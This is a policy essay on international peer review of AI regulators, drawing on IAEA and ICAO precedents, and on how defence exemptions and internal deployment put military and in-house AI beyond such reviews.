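# What peer review of AI regulators would miss: military programmes and AI used inside companies

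## What a peer review of AI regulation would examine

A peer review of AI regulation is a proposed arrangement in which experts from other countries would assess how one country oversees artificial intelligence (AI). The reviewers would read the country's laws, interview the public body that applies them and look at how that body does its work. Other industries already have similar arrangements. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how states supervise their airlines and airports, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organises reviews of nuclear regulators.

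The aviation audits give a fair idea of what a peer review of AI regulation would involve. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes audits that cover five areas of regulation, including legislation, and three of implementation, such as licensing and the resolution of safety issues. An audit can end in a "Significant Safety Concern", which means the state may be unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly. After one such case in the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

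Reviewers of an AI regulator would presumably ask similar questions: whether the law binds companies or only advises them, whether the regulator can demand documents, whether it employs engineers who can understand them, and whether it has ever fined anyone. They could settle only some of these questions by reading the statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which compares eight jurisdictions' rules on paper, notes that a binding provision may depend on later guidance and on an institution with enough authority to apply it.

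### Terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. Some definitions also require that a model could be dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reserves the term for models that could severely threaten public safety, for instance by designing chemical weapons or evading human control.

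A *civilian regulator* is a public body with legal powers over AI outside defence and intelligence. The EU's AI Office, for example, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models. Those companies' duties under the EU's AI Act became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in *AI View* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests or studies advanced AI, usually without power to compel companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is an example, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes its evaluations as voluntary. The institute also has no dedicated AI law behind it, because the government wants an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

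*Internal deployment* is the use of a model for real work inside the organisation that developed it, whether or not the organisation ever releases the model. For example, the British institute wrote that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, read the institute's letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

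Outside checks can take two forms. In a *regime-level review*, foreign experts assess a country's laws, regulator and procedures. ICAO's aviation audits are the standard example. In a *system-level inspection*, inspectors directly examine a particular AI model or facility, with access to its records and staff. The Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, did a limited version in 2023 when it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for dangerous capabilities. A full inspection would examine the company much more closely.

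### Why a state might accept reviewers but not inspectors

The main reason is that evaluating a model can expose secrets. For some tests, an evaluator needs only to type questions and read the replies. For others, according to Trager and colleagues, the evaluator needs to know the model's internal workings and the environment in which the company trained it. Someone who knows all this also knows a fair amount about how to build a rival. Trager and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that makes computing ten times more efficient. A company that disclosed it to an international body would risk disclosing it to competitors and hostile governments too. The model itself is a file, which a thief can copy exactly. The worry has a precedent, since some states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology.

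The same difficulty is worse on a military network. An inspector who learns enough to judge whether a defence system is safe also learns what it can do and where it fails, and few governments would share that information with a foreigner.

A review of a country's regulatory regime requires much less information. Reviewers need statutes, budgets, staff interviews and a sample of enforcement files, from which the regulator can remove anything sensitive. Officials of each company's own country still handle the detailed dealings with it, and Trager and colleagues compare these officials to a "firewall" between developers and international staff. Governments can also keep their own way of regulating as long as it meets the common standard.

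The firewall is incomplete because standards themselves reflect technical knowledge. An international body that sets a threshold for "large" training runs, for example, has to know roughly how efficient the best algorithms have become. The leading states also might not agree even to this much. The great powers have broadly shared interests in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper concedes that their interests in AI diverge, and some governments might treat any monitoring role as a way to see inside their rivals' firms. It is plausible that states would accept the arrangement, but this is untested for AI.

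### The 2023 proposal to certify jurisdictions

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the many international agreements on AI safety that researchers have proposed since 2023. *International Governance of Civilian AI* is the fullest early plan for reviewing regulators. The paper, written by twelve people from universities, think tanks and Microsoft, proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify state jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects.

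Under the plan, each state would adopt minimum standards into national law. The plan outlines these as three kinds of licence: one for models whose training takes more than, say, 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), one for firms that train large models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The IAIO would then judge whether a state had written the standards into its law and whether it could reliably enforce them. The enforcement judgement is modelled on the work of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, which rates countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their statutes.

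Participating states, rather than the IAIO itself, would impose penalties. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and withhold exports such as advanced chips from those jurisdictions. The US Federal Aviation Administration can similarly bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls below ICAO standards.

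The proposal also includes a clever option, which is to make these trade bans a condition of holding a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker ordinarily takes political effort, which every state would rather leave to another. If the ban is already in domestic law, the effort falls on whoever wants to lift it. The drawback is that fewer states might sign up at the start, and the arrangement could fall apart if one large market left.

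As an exception to the rule about jurisdictions and firms, a state that lacked the staff to supervise its companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them directly. The state would still handle legal penalties. This option is intended for smaller and poorer countries. States that host the most advanced developers would be expected to supervise those companies themselves, so international staff would be least likely to examine them.

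As evidence that such regimes work, Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Governments did change their behaviour, but the figures measure compliance with rules. They don't show whether criminals launder less money, which Trager and colleagues admit is hard to assess. An AI certificate would likewise invite people to confuse a well-run regulator with a safe industry.

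Military AI is outside the plan by design. The authors define civilian AI as everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. They give three reasons for putting the civilian side first:

- private companies, and not states, appeared to lead the field;
- civilian rules looked feasible, because governments were already discussing them at home and could borrow from existing international models;
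- arms control is slow and often fails, and civilian regulation should not have to wait for it.

Trager, Kreps and Harack write in a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that they expect military and intelligence systems to need a distinct regulatory approach.

The paper comes close to saying that military AI is more dangerous than civilian AI. It argues that militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, that competition between them can be fiercer than competition between firms, and that states that have fallen behind may have the strongest incentive to cut corners. It calls for military controls to be pursued in parallel. It also expresses hope that civilian rules will have some influence on military AI, since armed forces rely on civilian suppliers and civilian safety rules might become the standard that people expect of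 military systems. That hope is reasonable, but the paper offers no case in which this has happened with AI.

The paper also draws the boundary between civilian and military AI in two different ways. Its definition depends on who built a system, but elsewhere it bases the distinction on the context in which people use the technology. A commercial model that a defence ministry buys and runs on a classified network is civilian under the first test and military under the second.

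### Where matters stood in December 2026

A limited search of public sources up to early December 2026 found no peer review or certification of AI regulators by other states under way. The nearest equivalents are assessments made from a distance. OECD.AI, where the OECD published *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, keeps an index of countries' progress in implementing the OECD's Recommendation on AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries from published material such as agreements, court judgments and administrative decisions. To reach its top tier for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), a country must have rules on permissions, oversight and traceability, and must have taken regulatory action. In a loose sense, these assess whole regulatory regimes, but the graders are researchers who have no invitation from the state and no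 access to the regulator's files.

A peer review would require visits to AI regulators, and few exist yet. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, the EU and South Korea have comprehensive AI statutes, while Britain asks existing regulators in each sector to apply common principles and the United States spreads its policy across executive action and existing agencies. A dedicated American regulator for frontier AI was still at the design stage in July 2026, when the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

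A peer review would also need an organiser. In September 2026 a group of leaders headed by Norway and Finland asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The call does not commit anyone to reviewing regulators. By 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed it, but the United States and China had not (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). By October the coalition had grown to more than 30 countries, according to Komaitis (*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, 2026). Komaitis would rather build up many connected centres of expertise than create a single new institution.

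*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials would press the other members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A UN forum on AI governance first met in July 2026 and meets again in May 2027, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (Brookings). Either the G20 or the UN forum could take up peer review.

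### Two separate limits

If a review went ahead, reviewers would examine the regulator's rules rather than AI systems. They could establish, for example, that the regulator requires safety tests, but they would not run the tests themselves. The review would also cover only activities that the regulator has the legal power to regulate.

In an invented country, Arland, parliament has passed a law that obliges developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before they sell it, and has set up a regulator with 150 staff and the power to impose fines. The law does not apply to defence, or to models that a company has not put on the market. Eight foreign experts visit for two weeks. They read the law, interview the staff and check a sample of files. The files are in order, the regulator has twice delayed a release over poor testing, and the experts correctly conclude that Arland meets the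 international standard.

Arland's defence ministry runs a model on a classified network that is better at breaking into computers than any model on sale. The country's largest developer has given its engineers a model well ahead of its commercial one, and they use it to write code for its next model. Nobody at the regulator has the power to ask about either model, so neither is in the regulator's files.

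Even for the commercial model, the experts saw only a test report by the developer's staff, and they could easily have reached the same conclusion if the report had been wrong. Komaitis warns that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them, and a visiting team would depend on those companies in the same way.

Removing one limit does little to remove the other. If Arland let the visitors test the commercial model themselves, they might catch a bad report, but the ministry's model and the engineers' model would stay hidden. If parliament instead extended the law to internal deployment, the regulator could demand records from the developer and reviewers could check that it did so, but no foreign expert would have examined the model. The regulator and the reviewers would still have no access to the ministry's system.

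## How nuclear peer reviews set their scope and leave out defence

Both limits already exist in nuclear safety, where states have reviewed one another's regulators for two decades. The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) sends teams of senior regulators to assess how another country oversees its reactors, radioactive waste, hospital X-ray machines and other sources of radiation. It completed 149 missions between 2006 and 2024, according to the IAEA's online guide to the service, *IRRS home*. An IRRS mission is a regime-level review and probably the best working model for a peer review of AI regulators. Yet a country with nuclear weapons can host a full mission even if the ministry responsible for those weapons doesn't take part.

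### From the request to the report

A government requests a mission, usually two to three years ahead. The IAEA may suggest one, but the request has to come from the state. Officials in the host country then assess themselves using IAEA software, which contains questions on each topic drawn from the agency's safety standards. They answer the questions, attach evidence and write a plan to fix the weaknesses they find. The self-assessment usually takes more than nine months.

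Six to nine months before the visit, the team leader and an IAEA coordinator meet the regulator's senior managers to agree the terms of reference, which largely determine what the review will miss. The agreed scope settles which experts the IAEA recruits, which officials they will interview and who has to complete the self-assessment. The IAEA's 2013 guidelines describe a mission as a "peer verification" of the self-assessment's findings. An agency outside the scope submits no answers, so the visitors have nothing from it to verify.

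A full mission covers ten core modules:

- the government's responsibilities, including its laws and safety policy;
- the country's part in the global safety regime;
- the regulator's responsibilities, structure and staffing;
- the regulator's management system;
- authorisation, meaning licences and permits;
- review and assessment of the safety arguments that operators submit;
- inspection;
- enforcement;
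- the writing of regulations and guidance;
- the regulator's role in preparing for emergencies.

The host can add optional modules, such as one on how safety rules fit with nuclear security.

The team, typically 12 to 21 people, spends 9 to 15 days in the country. Its members read the documents, interview staff and watch the regulator at work. Under the 2013 guidelines, they should treat interviews as an exchange of views between colleagues, and the team leader should explain at the opening meeting that the mission is not an inspection or audit.

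If the government or regulator falls short of an IAEA safety requirement, the team makes a recommendation. It can also make suggestions for improvements that the requirements don't strictly demand, and it notes good practices that other countries might copy. The host corrects factual errors in the draft. Under the 2013 guidelines, the IAEA published the final report after 90 days unless the host asked it not to. A follow-up team normally visits two to four years later to see what has changed.

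### The rule on exclusions

Under the 2013 guidelines, a host state that wants to exclude particular facilities or activities should provide "a detailed explanation". The mission report then has to reflect the exclusion in the title and content of the relevant sections and in the executive summary, the part ministers and journalists are most likely to read. The IAEA's web page *IRRS scope* has almost the same wording.

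The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) replaced the 2013 edition. The IAEA's more recent online guide has a shorter version of the rule on exclusions, which covers agencies as well as facilities. A state that asks to exclude an agency or facility "should justify doing so", and the mission becomes a "limited-scope IRRS".

This rule is sensible and easy to follow. Without it, a government could remove its worst-run facilities from the review and then publish a favourable report on the rest. However, the wording is weak, because it uses "should" rather than "must" and neither version says what counts as a good explanation. A more serious weakness is that the rule applies only if somebody regards the missing part as an exclusion. If the host and the IAEA both assume that a programme was never part of the subject, nobody has to explain its absence.

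### The 2019 mission to the United Kingdom

Britain asked the IAEA for a regulatory review mission in March 2018, and the preparatory meeting took place in Liverpool in April 2019. A team of 18 senior regulatory experts from 14 countries, led by Ramzi Jammal of Canada, arrived that October and dealt with 16 regulatory bodies and government departments. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to the United Kingdom* (2020), this was Britain's fourth mission and the first full-scope one to cover both nuclear and radiation safety.

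The team criticised the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates radiation in most British workplaces. HSE had the equivalent of 8.6 full-time inspectors for about 16,500 organisations that work with radiation, and those inspectors found breaches at 70–80% of the facilities they visited. The reviewers concluded that HSE could not adequately oversee high-risk work and recommended that it hire more inspectors.

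The team made 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. A smaller team returned in January 2024 and closed 19 of the recommendations and 10 of the suggestions, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024). The second team also found that HSE still had trouble recruiting and keeping specialists, a problem the first team had identified four years earlier, and that this had reduced HSE's ability to do its job.

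The 2019 mission appears to have left out the reactors in the Royal Navy's submarines and the factories that make British warheads, although its agreed scope was "all facilities and activities and exposure situations regulated in the UK". The 27 organisations listed as involved include Food Standards Scotland and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, but not the Ministry of Defence (MOD) or its Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR). Neither body is on the list for the 2024 follow-up, which had the same scope.

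The 2019 report attributes most of Britain's radioactive waste to the nuclear power industry and "the defence program", so the reviewers knew that the programme existed and that it mattered for safety. They stated that the work of local councils was outside the review, but neither the title nor the executive summary mentions an exclusion of defence, and the summary describes the mission as "full scope".

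There is probably an innocent explanation. The IAEA's founding statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose, so everyone at the preparatory meeting may have understood "regulated in the UK" to mean civil regulation. Specialists would have read it that way too, but the exclusion rule exists largely for other readers, who lacked that background.

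### Who regulates Britain's defence nuclear sites

The reviewers saw part of the system that regulates the defence programme, because the civil regulator has some powers over it. That regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), took part in the mission, which reviewed its managers, training and procedures. ONR's *Regulation of Great Britain's Defence Nuclear Programme* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, lists seven defence sites that companies operate under an ONR licence. The Ministry of Defence operates most of the other sites itself, and its own Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator leads regulation there.

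| Where | Operator | Who leads on nuclear safety | What ONR can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven licensed sites, including the warhead factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield, the Barrow shipyard and Devonport dockyard | Companies | ONR for the site; DNSR for warheads and submarine reactors | Licence conditions, except where they would affect the design of a weapon |
| Naval bases on the Clyde and at Devonport; Vulcan, a former test-reactor site in Scotland | MOD | DNSR | General health and safety law and radiation rules |
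| Berths where nuclear submarines call, at nine locations | MOD | DNSR | Radiation and emergency-planning rules only |
| Submarines at sea | Royal Navy | DNSR | Nothing |

A submarine's regulator can change when it moves a few hundred metres. When it enters a dock at Devonport for major maintenance, it crosses into the licensed site, and ONR's conditions apply until it leaves and DNSR takes over again. Several retired submarines float at Devonport, just outside the licensed site, with their nuclear fuel still on board. DNSR is their main regulator despite the hazard, although ONR's guide acknowledges that storing so much radioactive material would need a licence in other circumstances.

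A foreign team with two weeks in the country could easily misjudge where ONR's remit ends, as British officials have done. A government review of ONR said its work covered the safe handling of hazardous materials at "authorised defence sites", meaning those that DNSR authorises. The government then had to publish a correction, the *Note of clarification regarding ONR's vires in defence* (2024). ONR does not regulate nuclear safety at those sites, or the security or transport of defence nuclear material anywhere.

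DNSR's conditions are almost identical to ONR's, but ONR's rest on statute and DNSR's on MOD policy and contracts. Where the MOD is exempt from civil safety law, its policy is to match that law as far as is reasonably practicable. The defence secretary can also exempt it from some radiation rules in the interests of national security. At the sites that DNSR authorises, ONR has no routine access to safety cases, the documents in which an operator argues that its plant is safe. It depends on talking to DNSR for much of what it knows about those sites.

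Some of the reasons for a separate defence regulator are about engineering rather than secrecy. A civil inspector would normally expect a reactor to have several independent cooling systems. In a submarine, each extra system could make the boat safer in dock, but it might need another opening in the hull, which could make the boat more likely to sink after an attack. ONR has therefore agreed not to seek changes to the design of the submarine reactor, and its inspectors usually consult DNSR before judging what is reasonable.

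Secrecy also matters, and some of the secrets are American. Agreements with the United States from 1958 and 1963 gave Britain access to American nuclear and missile technology and still restrict who may see information about it. A defence secretary who wanted the IAEA to review DNSR's work on warheads would probably need American consent first.

The MOD has the same duties as other employers under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, unless the defence secretary grants a specific exemption. But it is a Crown body, legally part of the British state. Criminal cases are brought in the Crown's name, and the Crown does not prosecute itself. If ONR believes it would have had enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, it can instead issue a "Crown censure", which it calls an administrative arrangement. A censure carries no fine, though it might embarrass a minister. ONR can also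 issue Crown notices in place of the usual orders to improve or stop a practice.

An IRRS mission has a module on enforcement. Reviewers who applied it to the naval bases would have found an internal regulator without statutory powers and an outside regulator that could not take the operator to court. They might have judged this acceptable for a defence programme. The 2019 mission shows that foreign experts broadly approved of ONR's framework for regulating nuclear safety, but not what they would have thought of DNSR's.

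### What an observed inspection tests

During the 2019 mission, the reviewers watched British inspectors at work at several places, including a nuclear power plant, a hospital, an industrial radiography facility and a waste site. The reviewers did not check the plant's reactor themselves. Under the 2013 guidelines, staff at the site should understand in advance that the visit is "not an IAEA review of their facility".

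The reviewers are there to see whether the inspector understands the rules, has enough time and equipment, and presses the operator when an answer is vague. They also try to speak to the operator without the regulator in the room, since a company may then be franker about its inspectors. One visit to each broad type of facility is enough for these purposes.

Suppose a peer reviewer visiting a hospital sees an inspector walk past a broken warning light outside an X-ray room. The review team might recommend better training for inspectors. The hospital would presumably fix the light, but the reviewers would not check the lights at other hospitals. If the inspector had spotted the fault, the team would have learned that the inspector was competent, but very little about the rest of the hospital's equipment.

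The IAEA reviews plants through other services. Its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) sends experts to a single nuclear power plant for two to three weeks to study how staff run it, including maintenance, training and radiation protection. The IAEA's *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* lists OSART and IRRS as separate services. Another service covers sites such as fuel factories and has its own manual, *Guidelines for the Peer Review of Operational Safety of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2024).

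An OSART mission comes much closer to a system-level inspection, but it still requires an invitation. It also covers nuclear power stations, so it would not have brought anyone into the naval base at Faslane. The IAEA has reviewed regulators and plants separately for decades, which makes sense because a plant can be badly run under a competent regulator or well run under a weak one.

### Treaties that leave out the military

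An unstated understanding kept defence out of the British mission, whereas the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, excludes it in the treaty text. The convention covers only nuclear installations, and defines a nuclear installation as a "land-based civil nuclear power plant", together with the storage and waste facilities on the same site that serve it. "Land-based" excludes submarines, "civil" excludes reactors that make material for weapons, and "power plant" excludes research reactors and enrichment plants, even purely civil ones.

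The convention has its own peer review. About every three years, each member state reports on how it meets its obligations, and the other members question it. The definition also applies to these reviews, so a state's report can be complete without mentioning any military reactors.

The Joint Convention of 1997, a companion treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste, is more flexible. It covers military waste only if the state chooses to declare it or has moved it permanently into an exclusively civilian programme. A government can thus bring part of its defence programme under review without renegotiating the treaty.

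Aviation has had a similar gap since 1944. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that established ICAO, applies only to civil aircraft, and treats aircraft used in "military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. ICAO's audits test how well governments carry out the convention's standards, so auditors examine the civil aviation authority but not the body that oversees air force safety. The convention does require governments to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for state aircraft, since the two share airspace.

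The scope of the Convention on Nuclear Safety depends on the kind of plant, which seldom changes after construction, while the scope of the Chicago Convention depends on what an aircraft is used for. An airliner that an air force buys to carry troops becomes a state aircraft, even though the aircraft itself is the same. The problem with AI is closer to the aviation case, because armed forces can use the same general-purpose models as everyone else.

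The states that negotiated these clauses included nuclear powers and countries with large air forces, which might well have refused to sign anything broader, so it would be unfair to call the clauses oversights. The civil reviews are useful, and they might not exist if their founders had insisted on including the military.

### What would carry over to AI

Much of the IRRS procedure would transfer easily to AI. An AI regulator could answer a standard set of questions about itself, host a team of foreign regulators, correct their draft and invite them back a few years later. The visitors could also observe an inspection, perhaps watching officials question a developer about a safety test and judging whether the officials understood the answers.

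The exclusion rule is worth copying in a stricter form. It should cover anything an ordinary reader would expect a review to include, whether or not the host considers it an exclusion. For the British mission, the reviewers needed to add only one line to the executive summary, saying that they had not assessed DNSR or the sites it regulates. In the invented country of Arland, reviewers would write that the regulator has no powers over the defence ministry's systems or over models that companies have not put on the market, and neither statement would reveal a secret.

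The standards would be harder to reproduce. Every IRRS recommendation cites a written requirement. When the team told HSE to hire inspectors, for instance, it could cite a rule that a regulator must have enough qualified staff for its work. Governments have had decades to agree on such rules for radiation, but have nothing as detailed for AI. The first AI reviewers would often have to argue about what good regulation is while judging whether their host practised it.

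Reviews of AI regulators would also need a faster timetable. Nearly six years passed between Britain's request in March 2018 and the follow-up visit in January 2024. That is tolerable for reactors because they run for decades, and most of what the team learned in 2019 was still relevant when it returned. An AI regulator might be dealing with several new generations of models by then, and a self-assessment that took nine months could be out of date before the reviewers arrived.

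The hardest part of nuclear peer review to transfer to AI is the ability of outsiders to see what is missing. A reactor is large, stays in one place or inside a submarine, and needs special fuel and a trained crew. Britain publishes the names of the licensed sites, the naval bases and many of the berths, even for its defence programme. A reader of the 2019 report who wondered about Faslane could find out fairly quickly who regulates it. The omission does less harm because outsiders can spot it.

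An AI model is much harder to spot. Outsiders can see a data centre from the road or by satellite, but they can't tell which models are running inside it or who is using them. Models like Arland's two hidden ones may leave no public sign, and a visiting team could read the regulator's list of models without noticing that they were missing.

Copying also makes the scope of an AI review harder to define. A submarine is in only one place at a time, so at Devonport the regulator changes at a known moment, at the entrance to a dock. The same AI model can run on a public website, inside the company that made it and on a military network at the same time. One advantage over the nuclear case is that a civil regulator that tests the public copy learns something about the military one, though how much depends on what the armed forces have changed. They might have trained the model further, removed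 its safeguards or connected it to weapons. A scope statement that named only the model would mislead people, because the reviewed regulator might have full powers over one copy and none over another.

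## How AI laws exempt military and intelligence systems

A *defence exemption* is a legal clause that excludes military, defence or national-security AI from a law's scope. These clauses differ in what triggers them, who decides whether they apply and whether any duties remain. A visiting review team could learn much more about exempt systems under some clauses than under others.

### The EU's AI Act and the word "exclusively"

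Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems insofar as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, applies to every type of organisation, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The act also leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged.

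Recital 24 describes the exemption at greater length. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they are not binding. The opening sentence of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* omits the word "exclusively", which makes the exemption sound wider than it is in the article. Three cases show how much that word affects the exemption's scope.

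If a company trains a model for one army and nobody else ever uses it, the usual reading is that the model is entirely outside the act and the AI Office cannot ask to see its safety tests. However, Article 2(3) exempts AI "systems" and doesn't mention general-purpose "models", which have separate duties under the act. A lawyer could argue that those duties still apply. The argument would probably fail, given the act's provisions on national security, but the text doesn't quite rule it out.

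If a company sells the same model to an army and to the public, it has to comply with the act because the model has a civilian purpose, so a developer cannot escape regulation by finding a military customer. The army's own use remains exempt "with or without modification", according to the recital's closing sentences in the copy published by the data-protection firm DATUREX. The AI Office could therefore demand safety tests for the commercial version, but could not ask what the army had done to its copy. This exemption depends on applying "exclusively" to each use separately. If the word applied to the model as a whole, a single civilian customer would bring the army's use under the act as well.

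In the third case, a police force takes over a model built for the army. Under the recital, the system comes within the act once someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily, and the new user must make sure it complies. The police would be answerable for a system whose training records might be secret and whose maker never had to write the documents the act requires. They might be tempted to describe the work as national security instead. Vogiatzoglou warns in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate from public security, which the act covers. For example, a police unit looking for a suspected bomber is arguably protecting both.

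The act names nobody to settle such questions. In practice the developer or the ministry makes the first judgement, and a regulator can challenge it only after learning that the system exists. A dispute could reach the EU's Court of Justice, which has so far distinguished between what a state does itself and what it obliges private firms to do. Vogiatzoglou explains that the court can examine a national measure that places duties on firms in a field EU law touches, even when the measure's purpose is national security. The AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", which seems to go further than those rulings allow, and a future judgment might narrow it.

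The exemption took its final form late in the negotiations, according to the same Verfassungsblog article. ECNL (2022), a European non-profit law centre, had asked whether an earlier draft exempted systems that a firm developed on its own initiative to sell only to armies. The final text does exempt them. The centre also asked whether peacekeeping and conflict prevention counted as military activities. That remains open because the act still does not define "military" or "defence".

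### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 exempts national security and national defence in separate clauses, and only the national security exemption has conditions.

The Council of Europe (2024) convention provides that a state "shall not be required to apply" it to activities that protect the state's national security interests. A state can still choose to do so. If it doesn't, those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and must respect the state's democratic institutions. The exclusion for defence is automatic and has no conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

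The negotiators took the defence sentence from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of all the organisation's work, as the convention's explanatory report acknowledges. The report says that other international law still applies to defence AI, and that a dual-use system, with both civilian and security purposes, stays under the convention insofar as its intended use is unrelated to national security. Ordinary police work is also covered unless national security interests are at stake. The outcome in the three EU cases and the difficulty with the police would be much the same under the convention.

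The European Commission (2025), in a proposal for the EU to join the convention, described national-security activities as "excluded". This omits that governments can choose to apply the convention to those activities, though the omission may make little practical difference, since few are likely to do so. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption". The phrase fairly describes the clause's breadth, because anything "related to" national security qualifies, but it overlooks the duties that remain.

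The more serious problem is that none of the AI convention's own bodies has to check those duties. States report to one another on how they apply the convention to public bodies and companies, and a state can leave exempt activities out of its report. While the convention was being negotiated, the Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations (CINGO) called the European Convention on Human Rights the "cornerstone" of the Council's work (*Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, 2023). Under that older convention, national security can justify limits on some rights, but the government has to defend the limits in court. Someone harmed by a security agency's AI might therefore win a case even if the agency's systems appeared in no report under the AI convention.

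### National rules

| Rules | What triggers the exemption | Who decides | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Nobody named; in practice the developer or user, then the courts | None under the act for the exempt use |
| Council of Europe convention: security | A link to the protection of national security interests | The state concerned | International law, human rights, respect for democratic institutions |
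| Council of Europe convention: defence | A link to national defence | Nobody named | None under the convention |
| US rules on federal agencies' AI | Use in a "national security system" | Normally the agency that runs the system | Separate security rules, partly classified |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Development and use solely for defence or national security | The government, by presidential decree | None under the act |
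| China's generative AI measures | No explicit exemption; the measures cover only services to the public | Nobody named | The armed forces' own rules |
| Japan's AI promotion act | No general exemption | Not applicable | General duties, without fines |
| Britain | No dedicated AI law | Depends on the law in question | Existing laws, with their own exemptions |

The American rules classify computer systems rather than AI models. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), a national security system is one that the federal government, or a contractor on its behalf, operates for purposes such as intelligence, military command or weapons. The statutory definition also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, but excludes routine ones such as payroll. In April 2025 the White House budget office set minimum safeguards for agencies' riskiest uses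 of AI, but these don't apply when the AI is part of a national security system.

President Biden's 2024 memorandum gave agencies separate instructions for using AI in national security systems (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*). A foreign reviewer could read the memorandum but not its classified annex.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes the same separation. Under the order, an interagency committee defends national security systems against cyber-attack, the Secretary of War defends the military's networks, and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, defends the rest of the federal government. CISA must issue binding directives, but the other two need only take "appropriate and expeditious action", which leaves an outsider with little to check.

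South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI that is "developed and used" solely for defence or national security, in the usual English translation. Read literally, this is narrower than the EU exemption. A commercial model bought by the army would not qualify, because it was not developed solely for defence. However, the act lets the government, which benefits from the exemption, set the details by presidential decree.

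China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They therefore exclude military systems and companies' internal tools without needing an exemption. Separate laws on data and network security leave the rules for military data and networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A review of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main civilian regulator, would find no gap in the agency's records, because the agency has never had the power to investigate the army.

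Japan's 2025 act appears to contain no general defence exemption, but an exemption would matter less there than under a stricter law. The act lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice, but it has no fines. The defence ministry has published its own guidelines on AI in weapons research.

Britain has no AI law, but AI laws could copy the way its data-protection law handles national security exemptions. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a minister can sign a certificate stating that national security requires an exemption from specified provisions. The certificate is conclusive evidence of this, although anyone it directly affects can appeal to a tribunal. The data-protection regulator publishes a record of certificates, with sensitive parts removed where necessary, so a reviewer can find out who claimed an exemption, when and from which rules. The EU's AI Act does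 not require anyone to record any of this.

### What international AI bodies may examine

An international body might fill some of these gaps if its mandate allowed it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has 40 members who assess research on AI's opportunities and risks, but only in the non-military domain. The UN forum on AI governance, created by the same resolution, appears to have the same limit. If the forum took up peer review, its members would probably have to change its mandate before they could discuss defence systems.

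The UN handles military AI separately. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked states for their views on it, and diplomats in Geneva have negotiated for years over autonomous weapons. Neither process sends experts to examine how a country supervises its military models.

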